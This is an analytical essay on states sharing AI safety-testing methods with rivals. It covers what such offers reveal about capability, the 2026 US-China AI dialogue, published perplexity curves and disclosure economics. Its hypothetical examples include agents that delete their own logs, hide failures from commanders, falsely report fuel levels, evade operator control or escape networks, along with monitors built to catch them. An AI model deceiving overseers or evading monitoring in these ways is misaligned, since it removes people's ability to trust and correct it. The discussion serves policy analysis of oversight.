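# Offering AI safety methods to a rival: what the offer reveals about capability

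## Why would a state offer a rival its AI safety methods, and what could that give away?

Assurance methods are the tests, evaluations, monitoring and engineering practices that developers use to show that an AI system will behave as intended. Companies apply them to chatbots and coding tools before release. Armed forces need them for systems that pick out targets, steer drones or defend networks. Good methods take time and skill to develop, and a state that has them can keep them secret, publish them or give them to a competitor. Giving them to a competitor is now a real possibility between the United States and China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models.

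Offering a rival AI safety methods can make the rival's systems safer. It also gives the rival a clue to how advanced the giver's AI is, and a rival that believes it is behind may cut corners to catch up.

Military examples help show what a state might offer. Suppose an army's target-recognition system learned to spot armoured vehicles from pictures of open desert in daylight. Before anyone relies on it in a northern winter, testers give it images with snow, smoke, camouflage netting and civilian lorries of a similar outline, and count its errors. They also check whether the system's confidence score for each identification falls when its accuracy falls, because an operator with seconds to decide will rely on that score.

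An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by issuing its own commands, needs monitoring while it works. A team that lets an agent defend a military network might add a separate monitor that logs every command, checks it against a list of permitted actions and halts the agent if it tries to widen its own access. A fail-safe is simpler in principle. When a drone loses its data link or two of its sensors disagree, it breaks off any attack and returns control to its operator. It is hard to demonstrate that this handover works under jamming, at speed and with an operator who was looking at something else.

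### The case for a safer rival

A state might offer a rival its safety methods because failures in the rival's AI could harm it too. If one side's warning software mistakes an exercise for an attack, the other side is the target of the response. An AI agent that escapes its operators' control in one country could spread through networks in the other. Neither government can inspect the other's systems or order repairs, so a worried government can do little except offer persuasion and help.

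RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, made this case early. It listed shared risks including geopolitical crises set off by the failure of an autonomous military system, the spread of dangerous biotechnology, and large accidents in economies that depend on AI. As a precedent, it cited US cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It also recommended starting contacts soon, arguing that experts who already know each other cooperate more easily when something urgent comes up.

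The most developed recent proposal is in Sheehan (2026), *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under this approach, which Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each government would act on AI risk because it thinks its own national security requires this, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange information that helps both do it well. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now and treats them as a bonus. The exchanges would cover emerging threats and ways of detecting dangerous capabilities, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade a human operator's control. Experts could discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial talks.

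The United States and China could each help the other. Sheehan credits the United States with the deeper tradition in technical safety research, and China with longer experience of regulating AI in practice, including mandatory registration and testing of models. Sheehan also considers the American lead in tests and safeguards far from guaranteed.

Sheehan's second purpose is mutual awareness. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume that it has abandoned safety to win. Talks can correct this even if the two sides don't trust each other. A Chinese official who tells American counterparts that Beijing takes some risk "very seriously" has proved nothing, but over the course of a dialogue it tends to become obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Sheehan would end the talks if China treated safety as a concession to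 trade for looser chip export controls, since half-hearted safety work would not achieve much.

Both commentaries are based on the interests of the two states, and RAND's adds an analogy with the Cold War, since there was no record of successful AI exchanges to draw on. This shows why a self-interested state might make the offer, but not how the rival would respond.

### What a gift can do

A gift of assurance methods can have three different effects, and the public argument has mostly concerned two of them.

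One effect of sharing a ready-made safety test is that a rival gives up less speed or performance for each unit of safety. The giver wants this effect, but it can also encourage riskier use. RAND compared safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can also help a driver go faster and more dangerously. A military that has more confidence in its AI may give it roles it would otherwise have left to people. If the system is somewhat safer but still unreliable, total risk could rise. The line between safety and capability is especially thin in weapons, because a target-recognition system that has stopped failing in snow is both safer and a better weapon.

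Sharing safety methods can also give the rival know-how that improves its systems. RAND examined several ways this could happen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, will instil whatever values the trainer prefers. A test of how well a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train models to help with them. Research into the inner workings of models, which aims partly at evidence that they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These are most useful to developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese developers are under US export controls. RAND accepted that China's researchers would probably discover most of this on their own eventually, but argued that even a few months' lead might matter a great deal if progress speeds up.

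The RAND commentary considered it safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk-management procedures, incident reporting and "red lines", the thresholds at which a system's capability or behaviour calls for greater concern. Sheehan would allow technical exchange when a method improves safety much more than capability. In Sheehan's view, Americans should probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". Where direct technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan would keep the discussion to general approaches to testing.

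The remaining effect is that the rival draws conclusions about the offering state's progress from the methods themselves, or merely from the offer.

A hypothetical example shows how the three differ. Country A offers country B a test for military agents that carry out missions lasting several days. The test checks whether an agent starts to hide its failures from its commanders late in the mission. B had expected to spend a year building a similar test and now needs a month, so the offer has made safety easier for B to achieve. If B's engineers also train their agents on the test missions, and the agents get better at long tasks, A has given away know-how as well. Meanwhile, B's intelligence analysts reason that A probably wouldn't have developed the test unless it had an agent that could keep working for days. They can infer this from the title page alone, even if B never uses the test.

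A method could make the rival's models 25 percent safer, add nothing to their capability, and still change what the rival believes about the giver. Sheehan's ratio does not capture that last effect. Favoring non-technical subjects, as RAND does, gives only partial protection, because a government that presses for a red line around a particular capability may be hinting at what it has seen in its own laboratories.

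### Why the inference matters in a race

Researchers study this kind of competition with race models, mathematical games in which competitors trade safety against the chance of finishing first. In a simple version, each competitor has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to adopt, knowing that more safety will slow it down. Whoever performs best after that slowdown wins and deploys its system, and the chance of a disaster that harms everyone depends on how much safety the winner chose. A competitor with a long lead can be careful and still win, while one that is narrowly behind can get in front by skimping on safety.

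In such a game, shared safety methods reduce the resources the rival needs to reach a given level of safety, and the know-how in them raises its capability. Inference from the offer changes only the rival's estimate of the giver's capability, which the rival considers when choosing its own level of safety.

In these models, the offer is a signal, an observable act or fact from which a rival draws conclusions about something it cannot see. The rival's posterior belief is the probability it assigns to a fact after seeing the signal. Suppose B initially saw a 30 percent chance that A had a working multi-day agent. B also thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A would make this offer if it had such an agent, and a 20 percent chance if it did not, perhaps because A likes to prepare early. In 100 imagined cases, A has the agent and makes the offer in 18, and lacks the agent but makes the offer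 in 14. After seeing the offer, B should put the chance that A has the agent at 18 out of 32, or about 56 percent.

B's next move depends partly on enmity, which is how much worse off a competitor is if its rival wins safely than if it does so itself. With no enmity, B would not mind A deploying a safe system first. If B sees a safe victory for A as nearly as bad as a disaster, it will take considerable risks to prevent that victory. Sheehan describes the United States and China as rival superpowers that each see AI as critical to the contest for supremacy, which suggests that the enmity between them is far from zero.

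B's response also depends on whether it thinks it can still catch up. A lead is contestable if the rival could close it by speeding up. If B now believes that A is five months ahead, an extra push on capability work might close the gap, and choosing to make that push is called pursuit. If B believes the gap is five years, the same push may look like a waste of money. A rival that had feared a larger lead could even be relieved by the news.

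In some race models, competitors who know each other's capability take more risk than competitors who know only their own. Sheehan hopes the race will become somewhat less intense if each side understands the other's safety practices. The models do not strictly contradict this, because they concern knowledge of capability. But experts would probably learn something about both in any serious conversation about tests for dangerous capabilities.

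### The US-China dialogue in 2026

The United States and China spent much of 2026 building a forum where they could exchange AI safety methods. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, former US officials defended the plan in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), arguing that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. By the same reasoning, Chinese officials can expect the talks to teach them about American progress.

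China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) cited a White House fact sheet saying that the dialogue would meet again by November and that a separate channel would carry messages about serious incidents. It remained unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to disclose. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), had the same two elements but used "artificial intelligence" where the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,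 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

On November 10, a week before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Neither government has come closer to describing an exchange of assurance methods. However, The Straits Times noted that Trump had said in September that new guardrails held little appeal because the United States might lose its lead.

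AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covered a November 20 interview in which Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He also called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it did not mention an agreement about military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasized the leaders' differences, reporting Trump's warning that regulation could hamper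 innovation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that by the end of the month neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

A working test for an advanced model could reveal a good deal about how capable a side's systems are, while a promise to keep a human involved reveals almost nothing. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention either side sharing such a test. The governments had planned a separate round of the dialogue for November, but it is uncertain whether it took place. On November 24, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the round as set for that month. Abiri suggested discussing what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring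 the talks back to assurance methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

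## What does a safety method reveal about the system behind it?

In the example of the test for multi-day military agents, B's analysts drew a conclusion from the title page alone. They would learn more by reading the rest, and they could also ask why A made the offer when it did and look for parts that A had held back.

### Having a safeguard at all

Engineers often build a safeguard because something has already gone wrong. Suppose A offers B a monitor that catches AI agents deleting entries from their own activity logs. A may well have built it after its own agents did this. An agent can delete entries only if it can find the log and get permission to change it, so B learns something about the skill of A's agents and the access A gives them.

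A could also have built the monitor as a precaution, or taken the idea from a published paper. How far B should change its mind depends on how easily A could have produced the method without having the system. In the earlier calculation, the offer raised B's belief that A had a multi-day agent from 30 to about 56 percent, because A was three times as likely to make the offer with one as without (60 percent against 20). If the method is instead a page of sensible advice, which A would have a 50 percent chance of offering even without an agent, B's belief rises only to 34 percent. If the method comes with records that almost nobody could produce without a working agent, and the chance of A offering it without one is therefore 2 percent, B's belief rises to 93 percent.

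### What a rival can learn from the contents

Testers learn most from a test that their models partly pass. If all models get full marks, or all get zero, the scores can't show whether a new model is better than the last. A rival can therefore estimate the capability of A's models from the difficulty of A's tests. If the test missions would take a skilled person eight to forty hours, A's agents probably complete some of them already, or A expects them to soon.

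B can make a similar estimate from thresholds. Suppose A's rules require a general's approval for any agent that finishes a fifth of the missions without help. A probably wouldn't have chosen that level if its agents had passed it long ago, because every routine deployment would then need a general's approval. B can guess that most of A's agents are still below the threshold and that A expects some to cross it.

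A list of known failures is more informative, because each entry records something that happened. If one entry describes an agent that began to report false fuel levels after thirty hours, B knows that an agent ran for thirty hours and controlled a vehicle. B can also use the equipment the test requires to estimate how much computing power A's models need and how much A can spare for testing. Some developers publish such figures deliberately. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well it can oversee its agents. Anthropic released the figures so the public could follow the pace of development, but competitors can use them for the same purpose.

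Safety methods also contain assumptions about how a model works. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is useful only if the model does its important thinking in writing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), predicted in November 2026 "further degradation" in the main ways of auditing models, and gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of the progress needed before development went past an agreed limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length. A competitor can infer from it that OpenAI still relies on such monitors and has already seen them weaken.

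Sheehan warns that in some areas, working out how to test for a capability is close to working out how to build it. To learn whether a model can evade its operator's control, testers need realistic tasks, a way to score attempts, and enough skill to get the model's best performance. Someone training a model to evade control would need much the same. Sheehan raises this as a danger of handing over know-how, but it also strengthens the rival's inference about capability, because a country with an excellent test in such an area can probably build what it tests for.

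### Timing and gaps

The approaching Shenzhen summit was enough to explain the timing of Bessent's November remarks about sharing testing practices. An offer made when no summit is approaching needs another explanation. If A refuses to share its test in January and presses B to take it in June, B may suspect that one of A's agents failed badly in the spring, or that A is about to deploy similar agents. A may also have replaced the test and no longer mind who sees the old one. That sounds less alarming, but it implies that A now uses harder tests.

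Omissions can also be informative. If a test has seven modules and A shares all but the fifth, B knows that A most wants to protect that one.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out details that could speed up other developers. METR added that it could not clearly describe some of the removals without revealing the removed information.

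Within days, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong was using METR's chart of capability scores to infer details about unnamed models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models, and took each pair to be versions of a single underlying model, about three weeks of progress apart. Another unnamed model scored so high that dprkay assigned it to Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. METR had also replaced one Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation for the recent speed-up with the words "redacted non-AI factor", so any reader could tell that this researcher credited something other than help from AI.

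In a thread on the same forum, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) combined METR's report with public test scores to guess how Anthropic's training had changed. Progress at OpenAI had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic had simply made the same change a year later. These guesses may be wrong, and dprkay pointed out that the error bars on the scores were very large. A rival's intelligence service could check the guesses against sources that forum users don't have.

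### How much different methods expose

The assurance methods a state might offer differ widely in how much a rival could learn from them. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Kind of method | Example | What the rival could infer | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting procedure | A form and a deadline for reporting an agent that leaves its permitted network | The giver thinks such an escape is possible | Low |
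| General test principles | Advice to test agents over the full length of a real mission | The giver has thought about long missions | Low |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Scored tasks that measure whether a model can evade its operator | Roughly what the giver's best models can do, and where it expects danger to begin | Medium to high |
| Safeguard tuned to one model | A monitor trained on records of one agent's misconduct | The agent exists, and it fails in particular ways | High |
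| Military test data | Error rates of a target-recognition system by range, weather and camouflage | The conditions in which the system works and those in which it does not | Very high |

The order mostly follows from the percentages above. Almost any competent ministry could write the incident form without owning an advanced agent, but tuning a monitor to an agent requires that the agent exist. Details can still move a method up the table. An incident form needs a list of reportable events, and if A's list includes "agent recruits other agents to its task", B will wonder whether A has seen this happen.

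How much a dangerous-capability evaluation reveals about the giver's models depends heavily on what comes with it. A set of biology questions written by biologists might reveal little on its own, but it would reveal a great deal if the giver included its models' scores, its pass mark and its instructions for getting the best answers.

Another reason military test data are at the bottom is that they show a rival how to evade the system. Suppose A's data show that its system misses 4 percent of armoured vehicles in clear conditions and 35 percent when white netting covers them. B may conclude that A is less advanced than it had feared, which might calm a race, but B's army will also start covering its vehicles with white netting. A cannot solve this by leaving out the weak points, because those are what another country's testers would most need to know.

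### Which safety topics suit rivals best?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) is the most systematic comparison of safety topics that rivals might share. It is based on technical features and historical precedents, not experiments. It assesses verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations against the same four risks. Cooperation might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival's strategic capabilities more than one's own, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner an opening for sabotage. A study of AI cyberattacks, for example, could expose secrets if it required a detailed account of a country's power grid.

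Verification mechanisms are technical procedures for checking a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computing power went into a training run. Bucknall and colleagues thought work on these mechanisms was unlikely to make AI more capable, because an inspector checks a stated claim rather than looking for new facts about the system. The parties can also agree in advance on how much an inspector may see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allowed observation flights to carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still notice what hardware and security it has, and a partner could hide a flaw in the shared tools and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggested developing the tools in the open and offering large rewards to anyone who found such a flaw.

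Protocols are written procedures and agreed good practice, such as safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, and standards for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). They record what all the parties already know, so sharing them need not transfer secrets or skill, or require access to anyone else's systems. Politics may be the greater danger, because states and companies have long tried to steer international standards to their own advantage.

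Bucknall and colleagues were more wary of infrastructure, which ranges from software packages to a shared cluster of chips. A partner could use the cluster for its own harmful projects or plant a backdoor in it. They were less worried about general software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect.

With evaluations, they worried most about elicitation, the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built this instruction into some products. A technique shared for safety reasons can therefore make the recipient's models stronger. A numerical test of a dangerous capability can also guide someone trying to create that capability, which is one concrete way that what Sheehan warned about could happen. Tests for false or biased content carry less risk, as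 does research on what makes any evaluation reliable.

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be less challenging areas for cooperation than the other two, but they did not advise rivals to avoid those two. They did not compare the benefits of cooperation in each area, so an area that looks riskier might still offer greater benefits.

All of these risks concern leaked information, improved capabilities or sabotage. The ranking changes once we add the risk that a rival will change its mind about who leads. Verification, one of the two favourites, can be among the most revealing options. If A states how much computing power it used to train a model, B may suspect a bluff. Once B's inspectors have confirmed the figure, B knows the size of A's training run. Shared infrastructure can be similarly revealing. The paper counts it as a reassurance that partners on a common system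 could more easily detect each other's progress, but this is a drawback for a giver that wants to hide its progress. Protocols do well on both lists, provided that they don't contain numbers from the giver's own models.

### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their training records

In late 2026 two American companies published figures on their own progress as part of an argument about safety. They released the figures to the public rather than to a single rival, and the figures concerned a proposed safety metric rather than a finished test. The episode is still useful because outsiders said publicly what they inferred from the figures.

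The yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of documents. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explained the calculation. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average them:

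L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

The result L is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, and lower values are better. A loss of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent on average (using the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

On November 22 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative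 capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

Two days later, METR's researchers used the chart to estimate how fast loss was falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) had data on 13 models, all measured on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's code. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI had not released. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A competitor could use the newer rate to calculate that a developer at 0.76 would need about four and a half months to reach 0.70 and about six to reach 0.68. Nobody knows whether the rate will hold, but OpenAI's competitors now have a rough date for something that its chief scientist considers important.

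Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed from the chart that pretraining had hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concluded that most of OpenAI's progress in that time had come from later stages of training. The chart then showed a huge improvement in GPT-6.2 and a further one in the internal model. So competitors learned that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and then recovered, and that the company had a better model in reserve. Raschka concluded that pretraining is still worthwhile, which is useful to any laboratory deciding where to spend its money, but also wanted to see the losses plotted against computing power. Without that, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI found better methods or just used more chips.

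There was less agreement about why OpenAI had sped up. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that public information explained most of the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guessed from the chart's labels that five or six months separated that model from the next big one, which is consistent with ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power. If gw is right, a competitor should expect OpenAI's progress to slow once it has used up the backlog, but if AI is now improving the training methods, the competitor should expect to fall further behind.

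The measurement is also uncertain. Mowshowitz reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be an artifact, and noted that OpenAI had admitted to using a small sample. Two broader capability indices do not show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) described METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the difference. METR published the hypothesis on December 5 in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

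OpenAI's leaders soon built on the disclosure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, noted that the statement refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress, and dismissed it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Competitors could interpret the proposal in opposite ways, since a company that is far ahead may want limits because it will reach the dangerous levels first, while one losing ground may want them to hold back the leader. If laboratories adopted limits based on perplexity, they would have to keep measuring it and show the results to someone, which would turn a one-time disclosure into a regular one.

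Anthropic answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noted that laboratories rarely share such data and published Anthropic's loss curve "in kind". Outsiders could now see how quickly both companies were improving, but they could not tell from the curves which was ahead. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explained that each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable.

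Differences in how companies split text into tokens make the raw figures still more misleading. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.80. If the other splits it into 1,250, its average is 0.64, and it looks much better. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit than it is. Some OpenAI staff replied that this was not hard to adjust for.

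Kaplan's main objection was that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Among the examples Anthropic published, oaoage lists three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, which suggests that Anthropic made those gains after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) picked out a larger difference at OpenAI, where GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

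Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a loss curve does not show. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as capability among the best of these models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading closed models. If it does, a rival that watched only perplexity would miss about half of the progress.

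A company could also manipulate its loss figure. According to oaoage, Anthropic warned that developers could change the figure by choosing a different training set-up or test format. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to make perplexity worse with only a trivial effect on the capabilities that matter. A laboratory subject to a limit would have a reason to do this, as would one that wanted its competitors to relax.

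Anthropic would rather combine several indicators, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Competitors would learn more from these than from a loss curve, especially from the last, which affects how fast a lead might grow. METR's November report was also about how much AI is speeding up AI research, and Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from it.

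## How much does an offer add to what the rival already knows?

How much a rival learns from an offer of safety methods depends on what it already believes. The same was true of Anthropic's loss curve, which was useful to competitors because they had not seen it before. If a former employee had already passed them the figures, they would have learned almost nothing from the post.

### One offer, two rivals

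Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief, is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the offer = odds before × (chance of the offer if A has the agent ÷ chance of the offer if A lacks it)

Suppose country B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that country A has a working multi-day agent, which is odds of 1 to 4. B thinks A would make the offer 60 percent of the time if it had the agent and 15 percent of the time if it didn't. The offer is four times as likely if A has the agent, so the odds become 4 to 4, and B's belief rises from 20 to 50 percent.

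Country C receives the same offer but is already 90 percent sure that A has a multi-day agent, because A's companies sell agents that can work for most of a day. Like B, C thinks A would make the offer 60 percent of the time if it had the agent. But C has also read several public papers describing similar tests, so it thinks A would make the offer 40 percent of the time even without the agent. The offer is therefore only one and a half times as likely if A has the agent, which moves the odds from 9 to 1 to 13.5 to 1 and raises C's belief from 90 to 93 percent.

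If C had used B's likelihoods, it would have ended at 97 percent. So most of the difference between the two countries comes from C's higher starting point, and the rest from C's familiarity with such tests. The effect on behaviour could differ even more. If each country speeds up its own work once it thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that A has the agent, the offer makes B speed up, while C had already done so before the offer.

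An offer can also leave beliefs unchanged. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. If A sent every country the same test each January, whether or not A had an agent to try it on, the test's arrival would be neutral, though B could still learn from its contents.

### What is already public

Rivals can learn a lot about American civilian AI. Independent testers publish rankings of new models, and a foreign laboratory with an account can run its own tests. If a developer releases a model's weights, the laboratory can also examine the model's internals. Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, known failures and safety tests. They also publish papers on monitoring and evaluation, often with results from their own models.

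State laws add to what a rival already knows. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess and manage severe risks. It also gives them 15 days to report serious safety incidents. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

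A rival can learn from a developer's framework which capabilities worry the developer and what it plans to do when a model reaches them. The framework's existence reveals little about whether the developer is ahead or behind, because the law requires one from every developer it covers. Incident reports are less useful to a rival than they sound, because they go to state officials. A foreign government learns about an incident only if the officials or the company make it public, or if its spies obtain the report.

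An offer of ordinary safety tests probably adds little to what B knows about a model that is already on sale. B can look up how well the model handles long tasks, and may have used it for some.

An offer can reveal more when it involves an unreleased model. Until OpenAI published its chart in November, outsiders could only guess how good its best internal model was. If OpenAI had offered a rival a monitor built for that model, the rival could have learned earlier that the model existed.

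Classified military systems are even harder to assess. No public ranking compares target-recognition systems by their error rates in snow, and armies don't publish system cards for them. B's analysts have to rely on budgets, exercises, satellite pictures and captured equipment. They can assume that A's forces have access to roughly what A's companies sell, but they don't know how much better the secret systems are. An offer that narrows this uncertainty can be informative even if nothing in it would surprise a civilian engineer.

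### Why keeping quiet can give something away

A can't avoid sending a signal by offering nothing. Take country B again, which believes before any offer that there is a 20 percent chance A has the agent. In 100 imagined cases, A has the agent in 20 and makes the offer in 12 of those. It lacks the agent in the other 80 and makes the offer in 12 of those too. That leaves 76 cases without an offer, and A has the agent in only 8 of them. If B was expecting an offer and none comes, its belief should fall from 20 to about 11 percent. Whenever an offer would raise B's belief, the absence of one has to lower it, although the fall is tiny if B thought an offer was very unlikely.

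Economists have studied a stronger version of this effect. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose closed boxes can each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can withhold it, but can't lie about it, because the buyer will open the box later. If the seller labels a box "at least six", the buyer should assume it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

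This is called unravelling, because silence loses its value step by step. Suppose five laboratories have agents that can work alone for one, two, three, four and five days, and each wants customers to think its agent is good. Each can prove its figure at no cost. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, three days, so the laboratories with four and five days publish their results. The average for the silent laboratories is now two days, so the one with three publishes. That lowers the average to a day and a half, and the laboratory with two days publishes as well. Only the laboratory with one day is still silent, so customers can work out its figure too.

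Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who may hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. The salesman can always tell everything, so he gives a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with an opinion at least as high as the full truth would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy can't be too optimistic on average. Since no report leaves the buyer's opinion too low, none can leave it too high, and the buyer ends up with the same opinion as under full disclosure.

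### Dye's exception

Unravelling depends on the audience knowing that the silent party has something to disclose. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model could, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know". That would be hard for a buyer, and no foreign intelligence service can do it.

Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One reason is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Jiang (2025) works through the model in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University. A manager has some probability of learning the company's value and can prove what they learn, but a manager who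 learns nothing can't prove that. Investors therefore don't assume the worst when a manager is silent, which lets managers with bad news withhold it.

Suppose a safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and there is a 25 percent chance that a laboratory has never run it. In Jiang's model, laboratories that score above 33 publish and the rest keep quiet. Out of 100 laboratories, 25 are silent because they never ran the test, and their systems would average 50. Another 25 are silent because they scored below 33, and they average about 17. A customer should therefore expect about 33 from a silent laboratory, so one that scored 10 looks safer by keeping quiet than by publishing.

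If the chance that a laboratory never ran the test falls to 4 percent, laboratories publish every score above about 17. If it falls to zero, unravelling is complete. A law that made the test compulsory would have this effect even if publication stayed voluntary. California's law is a small step in that direction, because outsiders now know that a large developer has at least a procedure for assessing severe risks, and they can ask about the results.

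A laboratory can also lose something by publishing. If every laboratory has run the same test and publishing loses each one the equivalent of 10 points, those that score below 20 will stay silent. Customers expect a score of 10 from a silent laboratory, so one that scores exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether it publishes or not. Jiang concludes more generally that companies disclose less when they lose more by disclosing, as they may when competition is stronger. For a safety method, the loss includes whatever rivals can copy from it.

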